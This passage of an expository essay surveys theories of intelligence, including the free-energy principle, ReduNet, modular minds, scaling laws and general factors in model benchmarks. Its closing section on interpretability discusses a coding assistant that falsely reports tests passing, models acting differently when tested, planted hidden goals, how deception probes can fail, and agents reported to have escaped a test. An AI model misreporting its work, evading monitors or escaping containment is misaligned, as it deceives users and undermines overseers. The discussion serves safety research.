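| 90% | 1.36 |

Free energy is lowest when the belief is 43 per cent, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives, and its value there equals the surprise. Gershman shows that minimising free energy with no restrictions on the beliefs is the same as using Bayes' rule. For perception alone, the principle therefore makes the same predictions as the older hypothesis that the brain reasons by Bayes' rule.

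The mouse cannot get below 0.87 by changing its beliefs. To make its future sensations less surprising, it has to act. According to the part of the theory called active inference, animals choose actions they expect to lead to low free energy. This favours actions that provide information or lead to sensations the animal's model treats as probable.

A well-known puzzle is why animals don't then shut themselves in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual answer is that an animal expects to be fed, so hunger would be surprising. Gershman explains that this answer requires the extra assumption that the value of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the animal assigns to it. If a mouse expects to be fed 90 per cent of the time and hungry 10 per cent, food is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than hunger. But a theorist can translate any preferences into expectations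 this way, so the principle would fit a mouse that starves in the dark as well as one that looks for food.

The main objection to the free energy principle is that it may be too broad. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* warns that a theory which covers everything from bacteria to candle flames may have no empirical content. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* describes the principle as covering any self-organising system with a statistical boundary between inside and outside. On this view, every such system can be interpreted as forming beliefs about its surroundings.

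Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, accept much of this. They call the principle almost tautological and agree that nobody can falsify it as mathematics. They compare it to the principle of least action, which physicists can use to calculate where a particular ball will go, though it doesn't explain how to throw one. Similarly, researchers can use the free-energy principle to model a particular animal, and an experiment can show that the model is wrong. *On Bayesian mechanics* notes that early work presented the principle as a theory of the cortex, while later work has treated it more as a framework for building models.

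The reply is fair, but the comparison with physics also exposes a weakness. One formula for gravity works for every planet and every thrown ball, whereas Gershman points out that researchers who use the free-energy principle choose different models, approximations and neural mechanisms for different applications. The principle is compact, but much of the information needed for a prediction is in those choices.

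Predictive coding shows how much has to be added. According to this theory, higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the errors. It is the best-known idea associated with the free-energy principle, and Gershman wrote in 2019 that it had ample empirical support. But deriving it requires several further assumptions:

- The brain's model of the world has a hierarchy of levels.
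- The brain treats its beliefs about different causes as independent.
- Each belief has the shape of a bell curve.
- A simpler formula stands in for the true free energy.
- The brain reduces free energy by gradient descent.

If recordings contradicted predictive coding, a theorist could drop one of these assumptions and keep the principle. Recordings that support it are likewise evidence for the principle and the assumptions together, and do not show which of them the successful prediction depended on.

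Some predictions come entirely from the added assumptions. For example, treating related causes as independent saves effort but leads to mistakes, such as beliefs that depend on the order in which evidence arrived. Gershman reports that people make similar mistakes. This is useful evidence about the shortcuts people take, but a Bayesian could have proposed the same shortcut without knowing about free energy. Comparing active inference with rival theories of cognition may provide more decisive tests. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to do this.

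### Building a network from a measure of compactness

Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, reject Kolmogorov complexity and free energy as goals for a learner because both are usually too hard to calculate. They propose two principles that they believe govern any intelligent system. Parsimony means finding the simple structure in observations and representing it as compactly as possible. Self-consistency means being able to regenerate what was observed from that representation. They claim that observations of the world do have such structure. For example, all the pictures of a rotating pen lie along a single curve, even if each picture contains millions of pixels.

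To measure compactness, they use the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to record an item's features to a chosen precision:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \det\left(I + \alpha Z Z^{*}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a table of features with one column for each item, $Z^{*}$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and $\alpha$ sets the precision. $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The determinant, $\det$, measures the volume that the features fill. Ma and colleagues compare the calculation to counting how many beans fit in a container.

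Good features should keep each class of items compact and different classes far apart. The quantity to maximise is therefore the rate for all the items together minus the average rate for the separate classes:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{all items}) - \text{average of } R(\text{each class})$$

Suppose there are two classes, cats and cars, with one picture each, and that each picture's features form an arrow of length 1. If $\alpha$ is 6 divided by the number of pictures, the result depends on the angle between the arrows:

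| Angle | Rate for both | Average rate for each class | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The measure is highest when the arrows are perpendicular, which makes the two classes easiest to separate.

Engineers normally choose a network's design and then train it. Ma and colleagues instead derive the design by starting from the raw data and moving the features in small steps that increase $\Delta R$. Each step becomes one layer of a network called ReduNet. The layer spreads all the features out, compresses each class, and adds the result to its input. This is much like a layer of ResNet, a popular image network that engineers developed without the theory. ReduNet's weights can be calculated directly from the data, one layer at a time. That might suit a brain better than backpropagation, the usual way of calculating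 gradients, which sends errors backwards through the whole network.

Deriving other designs takes additional steps. ReduNet becomes a convolutional network if the designer also requires that shifting a picture not change its class. To reach the transformer, Ma and colleagues replace an expression like $1/(1+x)$ with $1-x$. The two are close when $x$ is 0.1 (0.91 and 0.90), but the approximation fails when $x$ is 3 (0.25 and −2), as it is for the perpendicular arrows above. They then insert sets of weights that are adjusted during training. The result resembles attention but lacks the step in standard transformers that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. They present the connection as a conjecture.

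All of these designs existed before the theory, so the theory explains them after the fact. Ma and colleagues note that a ReduNet can fit its training data as exactly as a ResNet can, but a network that fits old examples perfectly may still do badly on new ones. A better test of the theory would be a successful design that engineers had not already found. ReduNet's layers carry out the simplest kind of optimisation, and Ma and colleagues expect faster methods to lead to more efficient networks. Those methods need extra connections that skip several layers, and engineers had already found such connections useful.

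Parsimony alone can discard too much information. A network that only has to distinguish cats from cars could represent every cat identically. Self-consistency is meant to prevent this. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into features, and another, the decoder, turns the features back into a picture. The encoder then extracts features from the new picture, and the system compares them with the original features. Ma and colleagues argue that a brain can make only this kind of internal comparison, since it has no other access to the world.

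The comparison can miss errors, though. An encoder that ignores colour will give a red apple and a green copy the same features. The two networks therefore play a game in which the encoder learns to detect differences between the original and the copy, and the decoder learns to remove them. Theorists have proved that this game leads to the right representation when the data lie on flat surfaces, such as lines and planes. Ma and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the same is true for curved surfaces, which are more realistic.

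In experiments, the system learned new classes one at a time without the abrupt forgetting of old ones that is common in other networks. It also learned from 50,000 small unlabeled photographs by treating each photograph and its altered copies as a class of its own. The features it learned still formed separate groups for the photographs' ten actual classes. However, someone had to choose the alterations, and that choice gave the system information about which differences don't matter.

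Of the three proposals, this one is the easiest to draw predictions from and to refute, because researchers can calculate its measure and build networks from it. It is less clear how widely it applies. Most of the evidence concerns images, and Ma and colleagues call their extension to three-dimensional vision and decision-making speculative. Building networks that maximise $\Delta R$ also doesn't show that other intelligent systems maximise it. Researchers could test the broader claim by measuring $\Delta R$ in ordinary networks and in successive areas of the visual cortex. If some of these systems recognised objects well without increasing $\Delta R$, this form of parsimony would be one good way to build a network but not a requirement for intelligence.

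## Is intelligence one method or a collection of special-purpose ones?

The free-energy principle, universal intelligence and parsimony all treat intelligence as one thing with one explanation. An older view is that intelligence consists of many special-purpose methods, each of which works only for a narrow class of problems. If so, a full explanation of intelligence would be a long list of these methods.

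### The case for a collection

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in *The Society of Mind* (1986) what trick makes people intelligent, and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought that intelligence comes from the variety of simple agents that make up a mind, none of which is intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, for example, one agent adds a block to the tower by activating others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place.

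In the 1980s, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran called perception a "bag of tricks". For example, people see a shaded disc that is lighter at the top as a bump and one that is lighter at the bottom as a dent, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is quick to apply and usually right, but it fails when the light comes from below. Ramachandran thought that evolution kept such rules because they worked, and that researchers should look for them instead of an elegant theory.

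The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument about the whole mind in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is an engineers' word for a clumsy solution that works. Evolution cannot start over, so it adds new parts to old ones. People, for example, find memories through cues instead of looking them up by address the way a computer does, so they easily confuse where they parked today with where they parked yesterday.

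These examples do not rule out a general principle. Light usually comes from above, so a system that followed Bayes' rule would also assume this when interpreting shading. A general principle might explain why the brain has certain tricks and not others.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that intelligence is one thing could mean any of these:

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
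|---|---|---|
| One learning method | The system gains all its abilities by the same procedure | Parts that learn by different rules, or abilities that exist before learning |
| One learned mechanism | After learning, the system solves many kinds of problem in the same way | Separate circuits for separate problems |
| One ability | Systems that are good at one kind of problem are good at the others | Scores on different tests that rise and fall independently |

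One claim can be true without the others. For example, gradient descent is a single learning method, but it could produce a network with one mechanism or thousands. Minsky and Ramachandran mainly objected to the idea of one mechanism.

### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, repeats the same basic circuit throughout. On this view, an area processes sight or touch because of where its inputs come from, not because it computes differently from other areas.

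Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, objected that nearly four decades later neuroscientists still did not agree on whether such a circuit exists. They suggested that the cortex may instead contain many different building blocks. Sensory areas might have circuits for recognising patterns, motor areas for producing sequences, and the prefrontal cortex for variable binding, which links a slot such as "subject of the sentence" to whatever currently fills it.

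*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), a companion document by Marcus and colleagues, lists anatomical differences between brain areas. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form, as neurons in the primary visual cortex. The most common type of inhibitory neuron also differs between the two areas. However, two artificial networks of the same design can have very different numbers of connections per neuron and still learn by the same rule. Marcus and colleagues call their list of building blocks a preliminary guess.

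They also used the AI of 2014 as evidence, noting that uniform networks had made little progress in reasoning or language. Transformers, which repeat one layer design many times with different weights in each layer, can now do both, so the evidence from AI now favours uniformity. This removes one reason for thinking that the cortex can't be uniform, though it doesn't show that it is.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

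Mriganka Sur and colleagues did the best-known experiments supporting uniformity. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light and had patches of neurons that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

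Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the researchers tested whether the ferrets experienced the light as a sight or a sound. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go left when the normal side received a light and to go right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, as if they had seen it.

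In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe an experiment in which destroying the rewired auditory cortex badly impaired the ferrets' responses to the light but not to sounds. Damage to the normal visual pathway had little effect. The ferrets were therefore using the rewired auditory cortex to respond to the light.

But Makin and Krakauer do not think the auditory cortex had learned a new kind of computation. Detecting a light doesn't require neurons that prefer particular angles, and the auditory cortex may have applied a general operation it already had. The rewired pathway also let the ferrets distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. This goes beyond detecting a light, but it does not show that the ferrets used the neurons' angle preferences.

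This criticism does little harm to Mountcastle's proposal, because if both areas run the same circuit, we should expect the auditory cortex to need no new computation to process light. The ferret experiments are weaker evidence about the rest of the cortex. Marcus and colleagues point out that the experiments involved only primary sensory areas, and that they knew of no successful attempt to send visual signals to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. The rewired area also kept some of its original properties. Thinking also depends on structures outside the cortex, such as the hippocampus, which Mountcastle's proposal does not cover.

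### What animals can do before they learn

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, not from clever learning. Many animals have little time to learn; colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, even when raised by foster mothers of the other species. If Zador is right, even a good theory of learning would leave out much of what a mouse can do.

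Innate and learned abilities often work together. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but each map depends on the place they explore.

The genome can't contain a full wiring diagram, though. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the human genome holds about $10^9$ bits of information, while a list of the connections in the cortex might need at least $10^{15}$, about a million times as many. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain.

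Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much such rules could achieve. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a label made of ones and zeros. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons as input and calculated the strength of the connection between them. With about 2,000 numbers, the small network produced all 600,000 or so weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The resulting network classified 94 per cent of digits correctly with no further training, compared with about 98 per cent after full training and 10 per cent from guessing.

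The digit rules did not help a network learn to recognise clothes. In a deeper network that recognised photographs, the rules for the first two layers gave a head start on reading house numbers, but the rules for the last two hindered it. This suggests a mixture, in which early layers are useful for many tasks and later ones suit a single task. A small genome favours circuits that it can repeat, but Shuvaev and colleagues note that repeated modules can't by themselves explain how a spider knows how to build a web.

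It is also unclear whether the brains of different species work on the same basic principles. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principles that mouse brains lack. Wack (2026) proposes instead that the brains of rodents, primates, humans and whales differ in how they generate and spread feedback signals, not just in scale.

### Arithmetic from rough rules

We know how language models are trained, so we can ask what mechanisms that training produces. The small network that adds modulo 113 learned a tidy mechanism. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open language models that had picked up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and found much messier mechanisms.

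The researchers first replaced the activations in one part of a model with those from a different arithmetic problem, to see which parts affected the answer, and then examined single neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most problems right. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responded because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range.

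No rule of this kind gives the answer alone, but several together can. In this simplified example, each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | **158** | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| **Total** | 2 | 2 | **4** | 2 |

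The right answer, 158, would still score highest if the model lost any one of these rules except "ends in 8". Without that rule, 158 would tie with 152 and 155.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar redundancy in the real model. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several relevant rules at once. The rules also appeared early in training and developed gradually, and there was no sign that the model had used a different method before them. This resembles Marcus's account of evolution, since gradient descent also improves what is already there in small steps.

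The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own ideas on a network. The models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit as children do. More capable models can avoid the problem by writing out the steps or running a program. A model may therefore have both a collection of rough rules for quick answers and a general procedure for careful ones.

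A bag of rules and an algorithm can also be similar. Like a bag of rules, the network that adds modulo 113 combines rough clues, one from each frequency. But one short formula describes all of these clues, whereas nobody has found a formula that generates the language models' rules.

Language models have become useful across many fields even though their mechanisms are messy. Companies now train them in much the same way, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, and the resulting models are strong in mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis. This is good evidence that one learning method can produce skill in many fields, but not that the models rely on one mechanism, because the same kind of training produced the bag of arithmetic rules.

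### How separate skills add up to a smooth law

Scaling laws show that a network's loss falls smoothly with scale. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen even if the network learns thousands of separate skills, which we might expect to make the loss fall in jumps.

They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. The share of predictions that depend on skill number $k$ is

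$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly skills become rarer, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a prediction is 1 if the network lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. The average loss is then the total share of the skills it has not learned. With $\alpha = 1$, the figures are:

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the latest skill | Average loss | Compared with the row above |
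|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 | |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.240 | × 0.61 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.135 | × 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 0.071 | × 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 0.037 | × 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.06% | 0.019 | × 0.51 |

Each doubling comes closer to halving the loss, and a loss that halves with every doubling follows a scaling law with an exponent of 1. Anyone who tested only skill 16 would see the network fail completely and then suddenly succeed. The average loss looks smooth because each new skill affects few predictions.

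If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network twice as large can learn twice as many. But the network needs about four times as much text to learn a skill twice as far down the list of skills ranked by frequency, because that skill comes up a quarter as often.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks typically learned each puzzle suddenly, but different puzzles were learned at different network sizes or points in training, so the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work when the data have the right structure.

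The evidence from real language is weaker. In six language models of increasing size, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so each doubling in size lowered it by about 5.6 per cent. If the theory is right, the frequency of skills should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The researchers took 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions, grouped those that would change the weights in similar ways, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which is consistent with the theory only because the method's estimate of the exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2.

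Most single predictions also improved gradually as the models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each prediction draws on several skills, but accept that learning may instead be smooth. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are separate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model predicts the exponent for network size well but usually gives too low an exponent for training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends their model to language models trained repeatedly on the same text, on the reasoning that repetition does not supply new rare skills.

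Even if the details are wrong, the calculation shows that a network can follow a simple scaling law and still be a collection of special-purpose methods. Michaud and colleagues mention the resemblance to Minsky's society of agents. The success of scaling laws is therefore not evidence that networks have found a single mechanism. Finding many mechanisms wouldn't rule out general principles either, though a principle of this kind would describe how a collection of skills grows without specifying which skills it contains.

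### Does general intelligence exist?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the argument that followed. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot remember and search enough moves. He said the illusion arises because we are general on the problems we can imagine, but there are many we cannot imagine (Fast Company, 2025).

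Scrambled photographs illustrate his point. If someone applied the same rearrangement to the pixels of every photograph, no information would be lost, but people would probably find it almost impossible to learn to recognise anything. An artificial network in which every neuron connects to every pixel would learn just as well as before because, unlike human vision, it doesn't rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

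Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build airliners.

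LeCun was talking about how well people do across all possible problems, and Hassabis about what a system could learn without practical limits, so both could be right. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is his weaker argument, because an ordinary laptop is also approximately a Turing machine and has no intelligence until someone programs it. Chess and airliners are better evidence, because natural selection could not have prepared people for either. Human abilities must therefore transfer well beyond the problems that shaped them, even if they do not extend to scrambled photographs.

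The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that a paper LeCun later co-wrote proposes a new goal for AI in place of general intelligence. Fortune reported in January 2026 that both men had said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### One factor behind many test scores

It is easier to measure whether there is one ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor behind all the scores. Researchers now do the same analysis on AI models, looking for the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In people, that combination usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

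Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in language models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares their result with an earlier study that found three factors. More recent analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, who is not the Krakauer who reviewed the ferret experiments. Their methods differ, so the shares are only roughly comparable:

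| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Part of the pattern exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high. He also reports that the factor has weakened as models have begun to specialise in reasoning, but his last period includes only four models.

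A large factor does not show that models have a single underlying ability. If $K$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the largest factor's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

so with five tests and a correlation of 0.8, it is 84 per cent. The factor only summarises the correlations, and a collection can produce those too. Suppose that there are 100 unrelated skills and that each test uses a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, which gives a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8. A hundred unrelated skills would then look like one ability that explains 84 per cent of the differences. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection to Spearman in 1916.

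The result also depends on whether one analyses overall test scores or individual tasks, because each score is an average over many questions and hides the differences between them. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed the individual tasks within two coding tests. The largest component accounted for 50.5 per cent of the differences in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5 per cent in BigCodeBench.

By the usual statistical rule, one factor was enough to summarize the models' scores on the 12 tests. But when Zhu used models' other scores to predict how they would do on tests of paid professional work, three factors worked better than one. The improvement was small and disappeared with some prediction methods. So one factor summarizes the scores well, but probably not completely.

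### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which improve together because customers want all of them and companies work on each one.

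Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found weak evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. Claude models were relatively good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that Anthropic's work on long tasks did not automatically improve the other two abilities. The data predate the newest models, so the pattern may have changed. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every ability improved together.

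A better test would be whether the models with the highest general scores still do best on a kind of problem unlike anything in their training. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to test because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which problems are new to the models.

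## Which kind of understanding would help to make AI systems safe?

Companies release language models without knowing whether the models' skills come from one mechanism or thousands. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. Researchers disagree about what would help most: a detailed account of a model's parts, a description of its high-level representations, tools for particular safety problems, or general laws.

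Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and the assistant replies that the program now passes all its tests when two still fail. The assistant may have made a mistake by misreading the results. It deceived the user only if it represented the tests as failing and reported success anyway to give a false impression. The reply is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from it alone whether the assistant made a mistake or deceived them.

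### Looking inside, from the bottom or the top

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues for reverse engineering because a model's behaviour is poor evidence of its honesty. He says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He hopes that developers will one day give each new model the equivalent of a brain scan, which would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power. They could then correct the problem with more training and scan the model again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment has worked.

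When Amodei wrote this in April 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. More direct evidence came from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the teams knew there was something to find. Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years and worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

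The comparison with medicine is imperfect because training can change a model in ways that affect the scan, whereas a tumour does not adapt to the scanner. Developers who retrain a model until the scan finds no deception may get an honest model, or one whose deception the scan misses. To find out which, they would need another test that they had not used in the training.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that we should not expect to fully reverse engineer AI models. They compare these models to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep only a short explanation in mind. They suggest that if a paragraph could explain everything a model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler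 model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used different data. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that seemed to perform one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

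Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons and work down, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for a pattern that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also argue against Amodei using his own comparison to a brain scan, which shows which areas are active but doesn't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron.

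Their argument about terabytes is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a weaker objection to trying to explain one behaviour. Finding out whether the coding assistant lied about the tests doesn't require knowing how it writes poetry. Their argument about unusual cases also counts against their own approach, because a single pattern for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does.

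Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, leads a team at Google DeepMind that has since moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team explains that it was disappointed by the progress it and others had made. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning by large models acting in complicated environments.

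The team now chooses a safety goal and a concrete task that measures progress towards it. The task could be to find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model, or to predict which changes to a prompt will stop a model from misbehaving. The team starts with the simplest methods, including reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and tries more complicated ones only if those fail. For example, if the coding assistant had written "two tests still fail, but I'll report success" in its reasoning, the team would not need to trace a circuit.

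Testing whether a method can find planted goals makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because a method that doesn't help will fail the task. But success is reassuring only if goals that arise by themselves are similar to planted ones. A planted goal may be easier to find, since the people who planted it had to be able to describe it.

### Can laws replace inspection?

Miolane, who studies the geometry of neural activity, wants to predict what AI will do. In The Transmitter's *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (2026), she discusses the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. She supports stronger containment and closer surveillance but objects that they only prepare people to react. She points out that engineers keep a bridge standing by calculating in advance how much weight it can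 bear, rather than by watching it closely.

Simon and colleagues make a related argument for learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI, but that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify which quantities matter. They also expect theory to help with safety by supporting interpretability, so they do not see it as a replacement for studying the inside of networks.

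Bridge engineers need both too. In a wide steel plate under tension, a standard formula gives the approximate length at which a crack suddenly starts to spread:

$$\ell = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress pulling the plate apart, and $K$ is the toughness of the steel, which engineers measure on samples. If $K$ is 60 megapascals times the square root of a metre and the stress is 150 megapascals, a crack becomes dangerous at about 10 centimetres. Doubling the stress reduces that length to 2.5 centimetres. An inspector still has to check each beam for cracks, but can use the formula to work out how small a crack the inspection must be able to find. Nobody has a comparable formula for how rare or well hidden a model's deception must be before it stops being dangerous.

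Unlike a bridge, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so a law that fits its test results may fail when the model is in use.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, gives a more general reason for doubt. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without simulating every moment in between. Other systems may have no such shortcut, a property known as computational irreducibility. If an AI agent and its surroundings form such a system, the most efficient way to find out exactly what the agent will do is to run it in those surroundings. Simplified models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things. In biology, for example, Fisher's principle explains why about half the offspring of most sexually reproducing species are male, but it can't predict the sex of a particular offspring and explains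 almost nothing about their other traits.

A reader's reply to the essay points out that some broad predictions about a single system are still possible. Someone who roughly understands how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict all its moves without running it. Researchers might similarly find a computation that a model uses to check whether it is being tested, change the result, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. The reader calls this example unrealistically optimistic, but it shows how detailed inspection could answer a simple question about one model without a complete explanation or a law that covers every model.

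### Did the assistant lie?

A scaling law predicts only the average loss, so it would be the least useful tool for judging the assistant's reply. Suppose that a model deceives its users in one reply out of 10,000, and that each deception raises the loss on that reply by 1. The average loss would rise by 0.0001, about a two-hundredth of the yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026. Deception might not raise the loss at all, because people write many lies and a model that predicts them well has a lower loss.

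A law could predict how often models deceive users without capturing what matters most for safety. Two models might each mislead users in one reply out of 1,000, one with no particular pattern and the other only when it could gain access to something valuable. The second model seems to have an aim and is probably more dangerous. Simon and colleagues emphasise accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict limits on the worst case. That is a sensible way to study training, but safety often depends on the worst case.

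Researchers could learn more about the assistant from a shared geometry. If all capable models arranged true and false statements in the same way, researchers could look for that arrangement in the assistant and check whether it represents "all the tests pass" as true or false. If it represented the claim as false, the claim would be less likely to be an honest mistake. But researchers would still need to show that this representation affected the reply.

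The evidence for convergence doesn't yet support such a test. Separately trained networks are most alike in which items they represent as most similar, and they may represent "the tests pass" and "the tests fail" as very similar because both are about the same tests. Deceiving someone also requires some representation of what that person believes. In networks trained to navigate, the torus broke down when they had to keep track of a second agent, so a geometry found in simple tasks might also break down when a network deceives someone.

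A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that a reply is deceptive. A common form is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j w_j a_j + b\right)}}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$. Researchers find the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ by training the probe on replies they have already labelled as honest or deceptive. A probe is cheap enough to check every reply, but it may learn the wrong thing. If every deceptive example came from a model that someone had told to lie, the probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. It would then miss the coding assistant, which nobody told to lie.

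Tracing a circuit could provide the best evidence about this reply. Researchers might find that features for failed tests became active, then features for pleasing the user, and that both influenced the words "all the tests pass". They could then weaken the features for pleasing the user and see whether the assistant admitted the failures. That would be much better evidence of deception than a high score on a probe. But tracing takes a lot of work and captures only part of what a model does, so not finding such a circuit would be weak evidence of honesty.

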